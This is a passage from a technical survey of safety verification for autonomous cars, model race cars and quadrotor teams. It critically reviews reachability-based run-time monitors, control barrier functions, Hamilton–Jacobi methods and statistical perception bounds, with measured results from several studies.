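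For a single vehicle, the network's sets covered 98.6% of the area of the tool's reference sets after one step and 95.1% after five. A set that omits reachable positions can't be used to prove that those positions will stay empty. The reference sets are overapproximations, so the vehicle may be unable to reach any of the omitted positions, but that would need a separate proof. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of wrong verdicts.

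The speed-up is also relative to a slow method. Even with the network, a check over five steps takes about half a second per vehicle, longer than the 0.2 seconds that one step covers. Their model of the car, with six state variables and tyre forces, is more detailed than the Munich group's, but the Munich program computed its sets for all surrounding traffic in 20 ms and kept the guarantee.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics of reachable sets, but bases them on each driver's observed behavior instead of the car's physical limits. The program measures how hard each driver brakes, accelerates and steers, encloses these values in an ellipse, and predicts the car's possible positions from it. If a driver has never exceeded 2 m/s², the set has a radius of 4 m after two seconds, compared with 10 m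 for a limit of 5 m/s².

The car plans two trajectories that share their first stretch. One assumes that other road users keep their speed, and the other avoids all the predicted sets. A designer can weight the two according to how cautious the car should be. The car can drive the shared stretch without committing to the optimistic prediction, because it can always fall back on the second trajectory.

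Yang and colleagues prove that the car stays safe and can always find a new plan, but only while the other drivers' actions remain within their ellipses. When a driver's action falls outside its ellipse, the program enlarges the ellipse, and the theorem requires that no such update happen within the planning horizon. This condition fails when a driver who has been gentle so far suddenly brakes hard, which is the kind of situation a safety proof is usually meant to cover. If the driver in the example brakes at 5 m/s², that driver's car is 6 m outside its predicted set after two seconds.

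A designer can avoid this by starting with an ellipse that already contains the hardest possible braking. But updates only enlarge the ellipse, so the sets would stay at their worst-case size and the car would gain no room.

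## Model race cars: verifying a learned controller offline and monitoring it on board

The Munich program plans a new escape for every trajectory it accepts, while a simpler form of run-time assurance relies on one fixed backup controller. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built a monitor of this kind for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale model race car with a laser scanner, a camera and a small on-board computer. Other researchers have tried to verify the same type of car offline, accounting for its perception errors.

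Both groups describe the car by its position (*x*, *y*), speed *v* and heading *θ*. With a steering angle *δ* and a wheelbase *l* of 0.45 m, the equations of motion are

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *θ*, d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *θ*, d*θ*/d*t* = (*v*/*l*) tan *δ*

and the speed settles at a value that depends on the throttle. These equations ignore skidding, which is reasonable below about 5 m/s.

### One second ahead, twenty times a second

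The driving controller issues a command every 50 ms. For each command, the monitor computes boxes that contain every position the car could reach within one second if it kept to that command. It also computes boxes for the other cars on the track, assuming that they hold their speed and direction. If the car's boxes touch a wall, a traffic cone or another car's boxes, the backup takes over. The driving controller regains control after 30 safe commands in a row (1.5 seconds).

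The monitor has 25 ms for each check. It first divides the one-second horizon into 10 steps and encloses the car's motion during each step in a box. If time remains, it repeats the computation with 20 smaller boxes, then 40, and so on. Each pass takes about twice as long as the previous one, so the monitor can estimate whether another will fit and stop if it won't. Every finished pass overapproximates the car's motion over the whole second, so the answer is sound whenever the monitor stops, and extra time only makes it less conservative. If a pass finds a possible collision, the monitor goes straight to the next finer pass, because the collision may be spurious.

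The algorithm comes from an earlier paper, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), which describes tests on small embedded processors, with an inverted pendulum as the example and a verified backup controller.

Musau and colleagues timed the monitor on the car's computer, a Jetson TX2, in 30 one-minute runs per setting.

| Car's speed | Time allowed | Average time | Longest time, averaged over runs | Checks that ran over |
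|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 5.1 ms | 10.9 ms | 0.58% |
| 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 10.4 ms | 24.4 ms | 0.00% |
| 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

A much more powerful laptop took longer, averaging about 15 ms of the 25 ms allowed, but it simulated a wide track. On the real track, which was little more than 2 m across at its widest point, most passes soon found a possible collision and ended early.

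Some checks ran over their time limit because the car uses ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program gets the processor. The longest times are only measured values, so they don't bound the worst-case execution time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, changed the algorithm so that a single factor sets both its precision and its number of steps. This let them derive a true bound, which was 32.861 ms at best on a microcontroller.

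### Collisions with and without the monitor

Musau and colleagues tested three driving controllers in simulation. Pure pursuit follows the centre line of the track and ignores obstacles. The disparity extender, which won an F1/10 race in 2019, steers towards the widest gap. The third is a neural network that computes steering angles from camera images. It was trained to imitate a centre-line controller on a track without obstacles. An earlier paper by the group, *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, covered four learned controllers but only stationary obstacles.

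Each controller drove in 12 settings, which differed in speed (0.5 to 1.5 m/s), number of cars and whether there were cones on the track. Each setting had five one-minute runs, so the published percentages convert into the following numbers of runs.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, monitor on | Commands judged safe, monitor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 73% |
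| neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 54% |
| disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 28% |

The monitor eliminated pure pursuit's collisions and most of the neural network's, but the disparity extender did worse with it. All ten of the disparity extender's collisions with the monitor on happened at 0.5 m/s with two cars on the track, where it had never crashed without the monitor. In those runs the monitor classified only about 17% of the commands as safe, so the backup controller drove most of the time and probably caused the collisions. Musau and colleagues don't discuss this result or explain why, across all the controllers, every collision with the monitor on happened with two cars and none with three.

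The backup, a slower version of the disparity extender, drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if an obstacle comes within 0.5 m. Musau and colleagues did not verify it, and state that the architecture as a whole therefore has no guarantee. A "safe" answer proves only that the car won't collide during the next second if it keeps to its command, the other cars hold their course and the measurements are right. Pek and Althoff's induction works because every accepted plan ends in a permanently safe state, but here nothing shows that the backup can still avoid a collision when it takes over.

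Musau and colleagues eliminated all the remaining collisions by using a much longer look-ahead, but the backup controller then drove far more often.

### What caution costs

Many of the monitor's alarms occur because it assumes that the command stays fixed. A car at 1.5 m/s that steers by 20 degrees and never straightens its wheels is 0.8 m to the side after a second. On a track 2 m wide, that is almost enough to take it from the centre line to the wall, though any sensible controller would have corrected its steering long before. The disparity extender had the fewest collisions without the monitor, but because this controller often steers close to walls and other cars, the monitor rejected a larger share of its commands than of any other controller's.

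Uncertainty about the car makes the boxes larger. Musau and colleagues let three constants in the speed equation vary within an interval and measured how much of the time the neural network was allowed to drive.

| Variation in the constants | Network drives, exact position known | Network drives, position estimated from the laser scan |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 77% |
| 15% | 76% | 65% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
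| 45% | 38% | 2% |

They don't report lap times. With an exactly known position, if the network drives at 1 m/s and the backup at 0.3 m/s, the car averages at most 0.86 m/s in the first row and 0.62 m/s in the third.

### Verified controllers that hit the wall

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) showed how much a proof can depend on the sensors. They trained 12 neural networks that steer the F1/10 directly from 21 laser distances. For each network, they tried to prove offline that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second drive around a corner, starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip. They succeeded for seven of the 12.

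The program split the strip into pieces 2 to 5 mm wide and took 1 to 2.5 hours to verify each one. Only about a tenth of that time went to the networks. The rest went to the car's motion and the laser measurements, since which wall a ray hits can depend on the car's exact position. Verification became impractical beyond about 40 rays, and a full scan has 1,081.

They then drove the real car through a hallway with the same dimensions. When they covered most of the reflective surfaces, the seven verified networks completed 64 of 70 runs without hitting a wall. With the surfaces uncovered, they completed 47 of 70, and two of the seven completed 2 of 20 between them. A reflected ray makes it look as if there is no wall in that direction, and the proof's model left out this effect. The five unverified networks did almost as well, completing 45 of 50 runs with the surfaces covered and 29 of 50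 with them uncovered.

### A bound on perception errors from held-out data

Nobody has an exact model of how a laser scanner and a neural network go wrong in a real hallway, so Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, measure the errors and use a statistical bound on them in the proof. In their version of the F1/10, the perception is learned. A neural network and a filter use 21 laser distances to estimate the car's combined heading and position error relative to its reference path. A fixed rule then steers 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the estimate.

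The bound comes from conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 19 test runs not used for training. If a 20th run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest error. The new run therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the largest of the 19 recorded errors, so that error is a 95% bound. In general, with *N* held-out runs and a permitted failure probability *α*, the bound is the *k*-th smallest recorded error, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up. For 1,000 runs and a 95% bound, *k* is 951.

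A single bound for the whole drive would be valid but too loose away from the corner, because the perception errors are much larger near it. An earlier method lets the bound vary with time, but cars that start further back reach the corner later, so the bound at a given moment has to cover some cars at the corner and others still in the straight hallway.

Geng and colleagues instead make the bound depend on the car's position. They divide the hallway into rectangles, take each run's largest error within each rectangle, and compute one bound per rectangle. Together, the bounds may fail in at most 5% of runs, so with nine rectangles and equal shares, each may fail in only 0.56%. If all 1,000 held-out runs pass through a rectangle, its bound is the fifth-largest error recorded there.

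A search program chooses the rectangles and can also divide the 5% unequally. It gives more weight to places that cars visit often and early in the drive, because an early error has more time to spread through the reachable set. Geng and colleagues use a separate set of 1,000 runs for this search, because choosing the rectangles to suit the same runs that set the bounds could make the bounds too small.

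### From the error bound to the distance from the wall

At each of 50 steps, a tenth of a second apart, the verification program replaces the neural network's estimate with the true value plus or minus the bound for the car's current rectangle, so it never analyses the network itself. If the true value is 0.03 and the bound is 0.05, the estimate can lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.08. The car may then steer either way, so the program has to follow both possibilities.

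The number of branches can double at every step, so the program merges similar ones when there are more than 300. It encloses each group in one larger set, which loses some precision. With a limit of 25 branches, the verification took 49 hours and proved that the car stays at least 9 cm from the walls. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and proved a distance of 21 cm. Higher limits did not increase this distance, although a limit of 300 made the total area of the reachable sets 6% smaller.

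If every perception error stays within its bound, the reachable sets contain the car's true path. All the errors stay within their bounds with a probability of at least 95%, so the car stays inside the sets throughout the drive with at least that probability. The table compares this method with the time-based one. Coverage is the share of 2,000 further test runs in which every error stayed within its bound.

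| Bounds depend on | Proved distance to the walls | Total area of the reachable sets | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position, nine rectangles | 20.95 cm | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 212.5 h |
| position, four rectangles | 16.55 cm | 2.596 m² | 97.1% | 225.7 h |
| time, weights fitted on 300 runs | 19.99 cm | 2.479 m² | 94.7% | 198.0 h |
| time, weights fitted on 100 runs | 19.29 cm | 2.626 m² | 95.6% | 252.5 h |

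On the race car, the position-based bounds gain only about 1 cm of distance and 1% of area, though they also have higher coverage. The coverage of 94.7% is consistent with the 95% guarantee, because measured coverage varies by chance with the runs used to set and test the bounds.

Position-based bounds helped more on mountain car, a toy benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They made the reachable sets 21% smaller, but verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based method. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), which introduced the idea, tested it only on this benchmark.

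### What a probability of 95% promises

The 212.5 hours cover a five-second drive around one corner. The guarantee applies to a new drive whose starting position is drawn from the same distribution over the same 0.2 × 1 m box as in the held-out runs. It doesn't ensure that the car is safe from every position in the box. If all the failures start in one small part of the box, a car that always starts there could fail every time.

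The new drive must also have the same kinds of perception error. Geng and colleagues' runs are simulated, so reflections like those in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway are accounted for only if the simulation produces them. Collecting 2,000 runs on a real car would take less than three hours of driving, plus the time to return the car to the start, and engineers would have to measure its true position throughout.

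The guarantee also weakens with each corner. On a track with four such corners, the permitted failure probability adds up to 20% per lap, and after 20 corners it reaches 100%, so the guarantee means nothing. Even without dividing the hallway, lowering the limit to one failure in a million drives would take at least 999,999 held-out runs, which is nearly 1,400 hours of driving around the same corner. Statistical guarantees thus have the same problem as the test driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to replace with a proof.

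In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car in a single motorway lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip, even if reaction time and braking force vary. They intended the proof as a basis for monitoring or verifying a neural network that drives the car. When they compared their model with the simulator provided for training such networks, they found that the simulator did not match its own specification. After trying to repair the mismatch, they still found numerous counterexamples, which they take as a sign of problems in the training environment.

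## Safety filters for teams of quadrotors

A safety filter can adjust a planner's command, whereas the monitor on the model race cars could only accept or replace it. If a drone's planner commands full acceleration and another drone is in the way, the filter may only need to reduce the acceleration slightly. To determine which commands still leave a way to avoid a collision, engineers either derive a formula on paper, called a control barrier function, or compute a table offline by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

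### A formula for two drones

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, start from the braking distance, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for cars, but let two approaching robots share the braking. Let *d* be the distance between the robots' centres, *D* the distance they must keep, *c* the speed at which they approach each other, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ their maximum accelerations. If both brake fully, the distance shrinks by another *c*²/(2(*a*₁ + *a*₂)) before they stop approaching. They are safe if at least *D* is left, which is the case when

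*h* = √(2(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*d* − *D*)) − *c* ≥ 0

The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time, so *h* is the margin in metres per second.

Suppose the gap between two drones is closing at 4 m/s, each can brake at 2 m/s², and they must stay 1 m apart. If both brake fully, they stop in one second and the gap shrinks by 2 m, so the filter must have them braking fully by the time they are 3 m apart. At that distance the square root is 4 and *h* is zero.

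Waiting until 3 m and then braking fully would work but is abrupt. Wang and colleagues instead limit how fast the margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γ* *h*³

The margin may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease goes to zero as the margin does, so *h* never becomes negative. For two drones, a suitable command always exists while *h* is not negative, because full braking then reduces *c* at least as fast as the square root falls.

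The filter acts earlier when the constant *γ* is smaller. In the example, it starts to correct the drones when they are 6.9 m apart if *γ* is 0.1, 4.7 m apart if *γ* is 1, and 3.8 m apart if *γ* is 10. With *γ* at 1, each drone has to brake at about 1.3 m/s² when they are 4 m apart.

### From the formula to a command

Once the positions and velocities are known, the condition on *h* is a linear inequality in the drones' accelerations. The filter solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It looks for the accelerations closest to the desired ones, subject to one inequality per pair of drones and the acceleration limits. ORCA has a similar structure but restricts velocities, which a drone cannot change instantly.

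One computer can solve the programme for the whole team, or each robot can solve a small one with only its own two acceleration components as unknowns. Robots solving on their own split each inequality in proportion to how hard they can brake. They can also ignore distant neighbours. In the example, with *γ* at 1 and a top speed of 2 m/s, a drone only has to consider others within 5.5 m. Wang and colleagues timed both versions in MATLAB on a laptop.

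| Robots | One programme for the whole team | One programme per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 60 | 28.8 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 100 | 238.3 ms | 8.1 ms |

These are measured times, but the worst case of a programme with two unknowns is easy to bound.

The inequality limits only the acceleration along the line between two drones. If they meet exactly head-on and both planners command them to fly straight ahead, they brake to a stop about 1 m apart and stay there. When a robot stands still although its planner commands it to move, Wang and colleagues' program shifts the desired command slightly to the left, and the robots then circle clockwise around each other. This works unless the filter has no permitted command left. The robots can still keep moving without making progress, because the filter does not take their goals into account.

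### What the formula takes for granted

The 3 m separation is enough only if both drones brake. If one keeps flying at 2 m/s, the other must start braking at 5 m. If the filter waited until 3 m, the drones would still be closing at 2.8 m/s when they reached the 1 m limit. For moving obstacles, Wang and colleagues therefore count only the robot's own braking and assume that the obstacle holds its velocity.

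A drone also has to know how hard its neighbour can brake. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, prove that underestimating this limit is safe. If each drone assumes the other can brake at only 1 m/s², the full-braking distance grows from 3 to 3.7 m. Their robots start with a low estimate and raise it when they see a neighbour accelerate harder than estimated. The proof requires that the estimate never exceed the true value, but noisy measurements can push it too high.

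If both drones start to brake 0.1 seconds late, they cover another 0.4 m and come within 0.6 m of each other.

### Solving the worst case offline

The formula accounts only for braking, although drones can also swerve. Suppose each drone in the example can accelerate at 2 m/s² forwards and sideways at once. If both brake and swerve in opposite directions, they can stay 1 m apart by starting when they are about 2.4 m apart, so the formula is conservative by about 0.6 m. Air taxis in forward flight need a different method because they cannot stop in the air and mostly have to turn to avoid a collision.

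Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the best manoeuvre from every state by treating the encounter as a game. One vehicle tries to keep its distance, and the other tries to cause a collision. Let *x* be the relative state of the two vehicles, and let *V*(*x*, *τ*) be the shortest distance between them within the next *τ* seconds if both play perfectly. For *τ* = 0, it is simply their current distance. From there it follows the equation

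∂*V*/∂*τ* = min { 0, max over *u*, min over *w* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) }

Here *u* is the avoiding vehicle's command, *w* is the other vehicle's command, and *f* is the rate at which the state changes under both. The product ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which *V* changes as the vehicles move. The avoiding vehicle chooses *u* to maximize this rate, and the other chooses *w* to minimize it. The outer minimum is there because looking further ahead can never increase the shortest distance found.

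A program solves the equation on a grid, increasing *τ* until the values stop changing. A state is safe if its final value is at least *D*. In flight, the drone only interpolates between the values stored at the grid points around its current state, 8 points for three state variables and 32 for five. It also uses the gradient ∇*V* of the stored values to find the best avoidance command, which is the *u* that raises *V* fastest.

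For two vehicles that fly at constant speed and control only their turn rate, the relative state has three variables. Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the set of unsafe states for such a pair in about a minute on a laptop. For two air taxis that also change speed, the relative state has five variables. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, needed up to an hour on one graphics processor to compute the unsafe set. A grid with 50 points per variable has 125,000 values for three variables and 312 million for five. Three air taxis together have nine variables, and a grid with 50 points for each would take up about 8 petabytes.

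Assuming the worst case can also be too pessimistic. If two drones can accelerate equally hard, a hostile one can cancel every evasive move the other makes. Without speed limits, the game then classifies every collision course as unsafe, however far apart the drones are. Choi, Aloor and colleagues therefore also solve a cooperative version, in which both vehicles try to keep their distance. They combine the two methods by using *V* − *D* from this version as the control barrier function in a quadratic programme. This gives the pair the largest possible safe set, but the guarantee again depends on both vehicles cooperating.

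### Three drones on a line

Proving that every pair of drones can avoid a collision does not prove that the whole team can. Suppose drone A hovers while B and C fly towards it from opposite sides at 2 m/s, each 1.5 m away. As before, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the minimum separation is 1 m.

- A and B close at 2 m/s. If both brake, they use up 0.5 m and end up 1 m apart, so *h* is zero and the pair is just safe. The same is true of A and C.
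- B and C are 3 m apart and close at 4 m/s, exactly as in the first example, so they are just safe as well.

But the formula for A and B assumes that A moves away from B, and the formula for A and C assumes that A moves away from C, and A cannot do both. If A stays where it is, B and C each need a metre to stop and end up 0.5 m from A. Swerving helps, but not enough. Even if A accelerates upwards as hard as it can while B and C brake and dive, they come within 0.9 m of each other. The quadratic programme has no solution, although every pair started in a safe state.

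Choi, Aloor and colleagues call such states a "leaky corner", a term from earlier work on reachability. In their example, three air taxis start in states that are safe for each pair, but come too close even though all three try to avoid each other. Finding these states exactly would require solving the game for all three vehicles together.

Pairwise avoidance can also waste effort. Chen and colleagues simulated three vehicles that each avoided whichever neighbour was most dangerous. The first and third vehicles avoided each other, though only one of them needed to, while the second and third moved closer together. The second and third then started avoiding each other, which brought the first and third closer again. After a few such switches, the vehicles entered each other's danger zones.

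### Keeping the guarantee for more than two

Chen and colleagues use the fact that the worst-case game guarantees a pair's safety even if only one of the two vehicles avoids the other. They decide which vehicle avoids which with a small integer programme, an optimisation whose unknowns are yes-or-no decisions. At most one vehicle in each pair has to avoid the other, and each vehicle has to avoid at most one other. Three vehicles form three pairs, so each vehicle can be responsible for one pair. The first avoids the second, the second avoids the third, and the third avoids the first. Chen and colleagues prove that the three vehicles never collide if each starts in a state from which it can avoid the vehicle assigned to it.

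The proof holds only for teams of up to three vehicles, because four vehicles form six pairs and only four of those pairs can be covered. In 200 simulated runs for each team size up to eight vehicles, the role assignment clearly outperformed simple pairwise avoidance. A single program has to assign the roles for all vehicles, which requires communication or a central computer.

Choi, Aloor and colleagues instead try to prevent crowding. They prove that a vehicle and its neighbours have safe manoeuvres available if every pair is safe and at most one neighbour is close enough to force a collision with the vehicle, because the others can avoid it whatever it does. But the result holds only from one vehicle's perspective, and the neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with each other. They address this with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is penalised when several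 vehicles approach within a "potential conflict range". The filter then handles only the most dangerous neighbour.

The paper sets this range to 1 m for small drones, which is less than its definition requires. Two drones may approach each other at 2 m/s, each can accelerate at 0.5 m/s², and they must stay 0.5 m apart. If they are 1 m apart and closing at that speed, they will come too close in just over a quarter of a second, whatever they do. The range affects only the training, so the proof for pairs still holds, but the network learns to start avoiding crowding later than the theory calls for.

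Unlike air taxis, quadrotors can stop and hover. Wang and colleagues replace the barrier function with a stricter one, under which any two robots can brake to a standstill without coming too close. If the quadratic programme has no solution, the robot brakes fully and waits until a solution exists again. In the example with three drones, B and C would have to start braking 2 m from A and would stop in time.

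The stricter function requires more space between drones. Two drones flying side by side at 2 m/s must stay 2 m apart instead of 1 m, because the filter leaves room for both to brake. In a simulation with two robots, the filter intervened for 5.4 seconds with the stricter function and 4.5 seconds with the original. Wang and colleagues prove that two robots stay apart if both start to brake at the same moment. They also state as a theorem that a robot is always safe under this scheme, but their short proof does not analyse the case in which one robot brakes while its neighbour continues under the quadratic programme.

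### What the motors can do

So far each drone has been a point that can accelerate in any direction at once. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and its motors need time to tilt it. In *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (2017), Wang, Ames and Egerstedt therefore control the fourth derivative of the position, which corresponds to the torques of the motors. If *h* depends only on the positions, the command appears only after differentiating *h* four times, and the condition becomes

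*h*⁗ + *k*₃*h*‴ + *k*₂*h*″ + *k*₁*h*′ + *k*₀*h* ≥ 0

With suitable constants, *h* stays non-negative, provided that *h* and three combinations of *h* and its derivatives are non-negative at the start. These conditions rule out starts where the drones are already approaching too fast. The protected region around each drone is a box with rounded edges, stretched vertically because the air pushed down by one drone can make another below it crash. Wang and colleagues measured the necessary height by flying one drone over another until the lower one became unstable.

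They also prove that these constraints never conflict, however many drones there are. If all the drones accelerate away from a common centre, the distance between every pair grows, and a large enough acceleration satisfies all the constraints at once. The proof assumes unlimited control, so it does not cover the quadratic programme they actually solve, which limits the command.

The motors' limits matter even for two drones. In a simulation of two quadrotors flying past each other, the filter made one pitch by 70° and use 2.8 times the thrust needed to hover. Much of this effort was spent returning to the planned path after the danger had passed. Wang and colleagues then held back the planned position whenever the drone fell behind it. This reduced the pitch to 25° and the thrust to 1.2 times that needed to hover, and the drones still finished within the same 6 seconds. If a path still exceeds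 the motors' limits, the program slows the plan further and tries again. They did not prove that this always produces a path the drones can fly.

### Flight tests

| Experiment | Drones | Where the filter ran | Commands per second | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2017 | 5 | ground computer | 50 | 25 cm |
| Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | laptop | 10 | 50 cm |

Both groups flew Crazyflies and tracked them with cameras around the room. In Wang and colleagues' first test, four drones hovered in a square with sides of 35 cm while a fifth flew through in 3.4 seconds. On a straight path, it would have passed within 18 cm of all four. In the second test, the four drones circled at about 0.7 m/s. No drones collided in either test.

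The filter corrected the path of a simulated point, which the real drone then followed. The proof therefore covers the simulated points, and the 25 cm distance had to allow for tracking errors, the differences between these points and the drones' actual positions. Wang and colleagues chose the distance for this purpose, but they do not report how large the errors were. They ran their larger tests of the braking formula on eight wheeled robots that swapped places.

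In Choi, Aloor and colleagues' test, three drones had to pass through the same two waypoints before landing. They took 12.95 seconds with a network trained alongside the filter and 25.29 seconds with one trained without it. The second network sent a drone towards a waypoint that others were passing through, so the filter held it back and it had to come round again. The drones received a command every 0.1 seconds, and two drones at top speed can get 20 cm closer to each other in that time. The barrier condition has to hold at every instant, so a complete proof would need an extra margin for the time between commands.

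Simulations with more vehicles show how much the missing proof matters. Choi, Aloor and colleagues had eight drones cross between two lines and compared their method with a learned barrier function and a hand-made one similar to Wang and colleagues'. Over 25 runs, drones were too close together in about 9% of the recorded data with each of the other methods and never with theirs. But with 16 air taxis at an intersection, vehicles using their method were too close in 0.056% of the data, almost the same as the 0.058% for a network trained without regard to safety. The main gain there was in travel time, which fell from 987 to 661 seconds.

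### Learned barrier and value functions

A neural network can replace a table that is too large to store. *DeepReach* (2020) trains one to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states rather than on a grid. After 160,000 training steps, the network produced a value function for a three-vehicle system with nine state variables that accounts for the three-way conflicts pairwise tables leave out.

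The network only approximates the solution, so its safe set can be wrong. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) checked such a network for three vehicles and found that its safe set contained states that lead to a collision. The paper's method estimates the network's largest error from sampled states and shrinks the safe set to account for it, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The corrected set was 26% smaller than the learned one. For single vehicles with three state variables, the reductions were 0% and 10%, which suggests that the networks become less accurate as variables are added.

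Learned barrier functions can also handle a changing number of neighbours. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) use a graph neural network, which takes in any number of neighbours and combines what it computes for each. They trained it with 8 simulated drones and ran it with over 1,000. They also prove that a single function, called a graph control barrier function, keeps a team of any size safe if it satisfies the barrier condition. Training yields only a candidate, which may not satisfy that condition.

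Their results suggest that the candidate does not always satisfy it. The success rate rose from under 10% with their earlier version to over 55% in complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, and from about 20% to over 95% in crowded two-dimensional environments. A run counts as a success only if the drones avoid collisions and reach their goals, so not every failure is a collision. Eight real Crazyflies swapped places using the method.

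Newer work with flight tests has improved the filter more for single drones than for teams. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the fourth-derivative condition to a quadrotor's full nonlinear equations. The filter ran on the drone's own computer 250 times a second, five times as often as Wang and colleagues' controller. In three flights among fixed obstacles, the drone reached its goal without a collision, and its barrier functions never became negative.

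Using a learned barrier function, Derajić flew one Crazyflie among five moving obstacles without a collision, while two other filters failed in the same scenario. Derajić describes this single flight as a demonstration, not a statistical comparison. In a test with a delivery robot on the ground, the learned function briefly dropped below zero near a pedestrian, and the robot avoided a collision because of an extra buffer around it. Like the 25 cm margin in Wang and colleagues' flights, this buffer helped prevent collisions but was not part of the proof.

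Motor limits also remain an open problem for a single drone among several obstacles. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) varies the acceleration limit and speed of a simulated quadrotor and measures how they affect its clearance, tracking error and whether the quadratic programme still has a solution.

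## Eight drones outdoors: run-time verification over a slow radio

The quadrotor teams in the last section flew indoors, where cameras around the room measured their positions. Outdoors, small drones have to rely on GPS and low-power radios. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 papers on drone and robot swarms published at four robotics and control conferences over the past five years. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three drones. Phillips and colleagues then installed a reachability check on eight drones and tried to make them collide.

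### A check every half second

Each drone carries a GPS receiver, a flight controller that runs the motors, a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small, cheap computer) and a radio that exchanges messages directly with the other drones. The Raspberry Pi starts a new check every half second.

1. It computes a box that contains every position the drone can reach in the next 4 seconds if it keeps moving as it does now.
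2. It broadcasts the box, together with the time at which it computed it.
3. When a box arrives from another drone, the program discards it if its 4 seconds have already passed. Otherwise it compares the box with the drone's own.
4. If the two boxes overlap, the program orders the flight controller to brake. The drone then hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

This is run-time assurance with braking as the backup. Phillips and colleagues found a centralised version too unreliable with these radios. Their first program, written in Python, was also too slow, so they rewrote it in C++.

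### How face-lifting builds the box

The computation, called face-lifting, is the same one Musau and colleagues used on model race cars. The program starts with a box around the measured position and velocity, wide enough to cover the measurement errors. For each face, it finds the fastest outward speed that any nearby state could have during the next time step, and moves the face outwards by that speed times the length of the step. No trajectory can get past the moved faces during the step, so the new box contains them all.

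Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s and slows down at 2 m/s². The program allows for errors of 1.5 m in position and 1.5 m/s in speed. If it treats the 4 seconds as a single step, it must use the highest initial speed, 11.5 m/s, throughout. The front face is then 47.5 m ahead, although the drone can get no further than 31.5 m in this model. With two steps of 2 seconds, the program uses 11.5 m/s for the first step and 7.5 m/s for the second, and the face is 39.5 m ahead. Each time the program halves the step, the excess over 31.5 m also halves.

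| Pass | Time steps | Front face of the box | Total computing time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 s | 47.5 m | 0.8 ms |
| 2 | 2 of 2 s | 39.5 m | 1.5 ms |
| 3 | 4 of 1 s | 35.5 m | 3.0 ms |
| 4 | 8 of 0.5 s | 33.5 m | 5.7 ms |

The times come from a curve that Phillips and colleagues fitted to measurements on a Raspberry Pi. They found that after about 4 ms, further passes shrank the largest boxes by less than the 1.5 m allowed for GPS errors, so they set a limit of 5 ms. Stopping too early causes false alarms. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after 1 ms of computation but not after 50 ms.

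The drones broadcast a single box for the whole 4 seconds because the boxes for the individual time steps can number in the hundreds, too many to send (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, an extended version of the 2019 conference paper that introduced the method). This box is conservative because it doesn't record where the drone will be at each moment. If one drone follows another at 10 m/s, its box reaches 40 m ahead, so it brakes unless the gap is larger, even though the drone in front is flying just as fast. A drone flying diagonally at 10 m/s has a square box with 28 m sides, although it will fly only along the diagonal.

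### Sending every drone to the same point

Phillips and colleagues first tested the program in a simulator, using the same software package as on the drones. The simulated radio network had no delays and lost no messages, so the main problem in the outdoor flights could not appear there.

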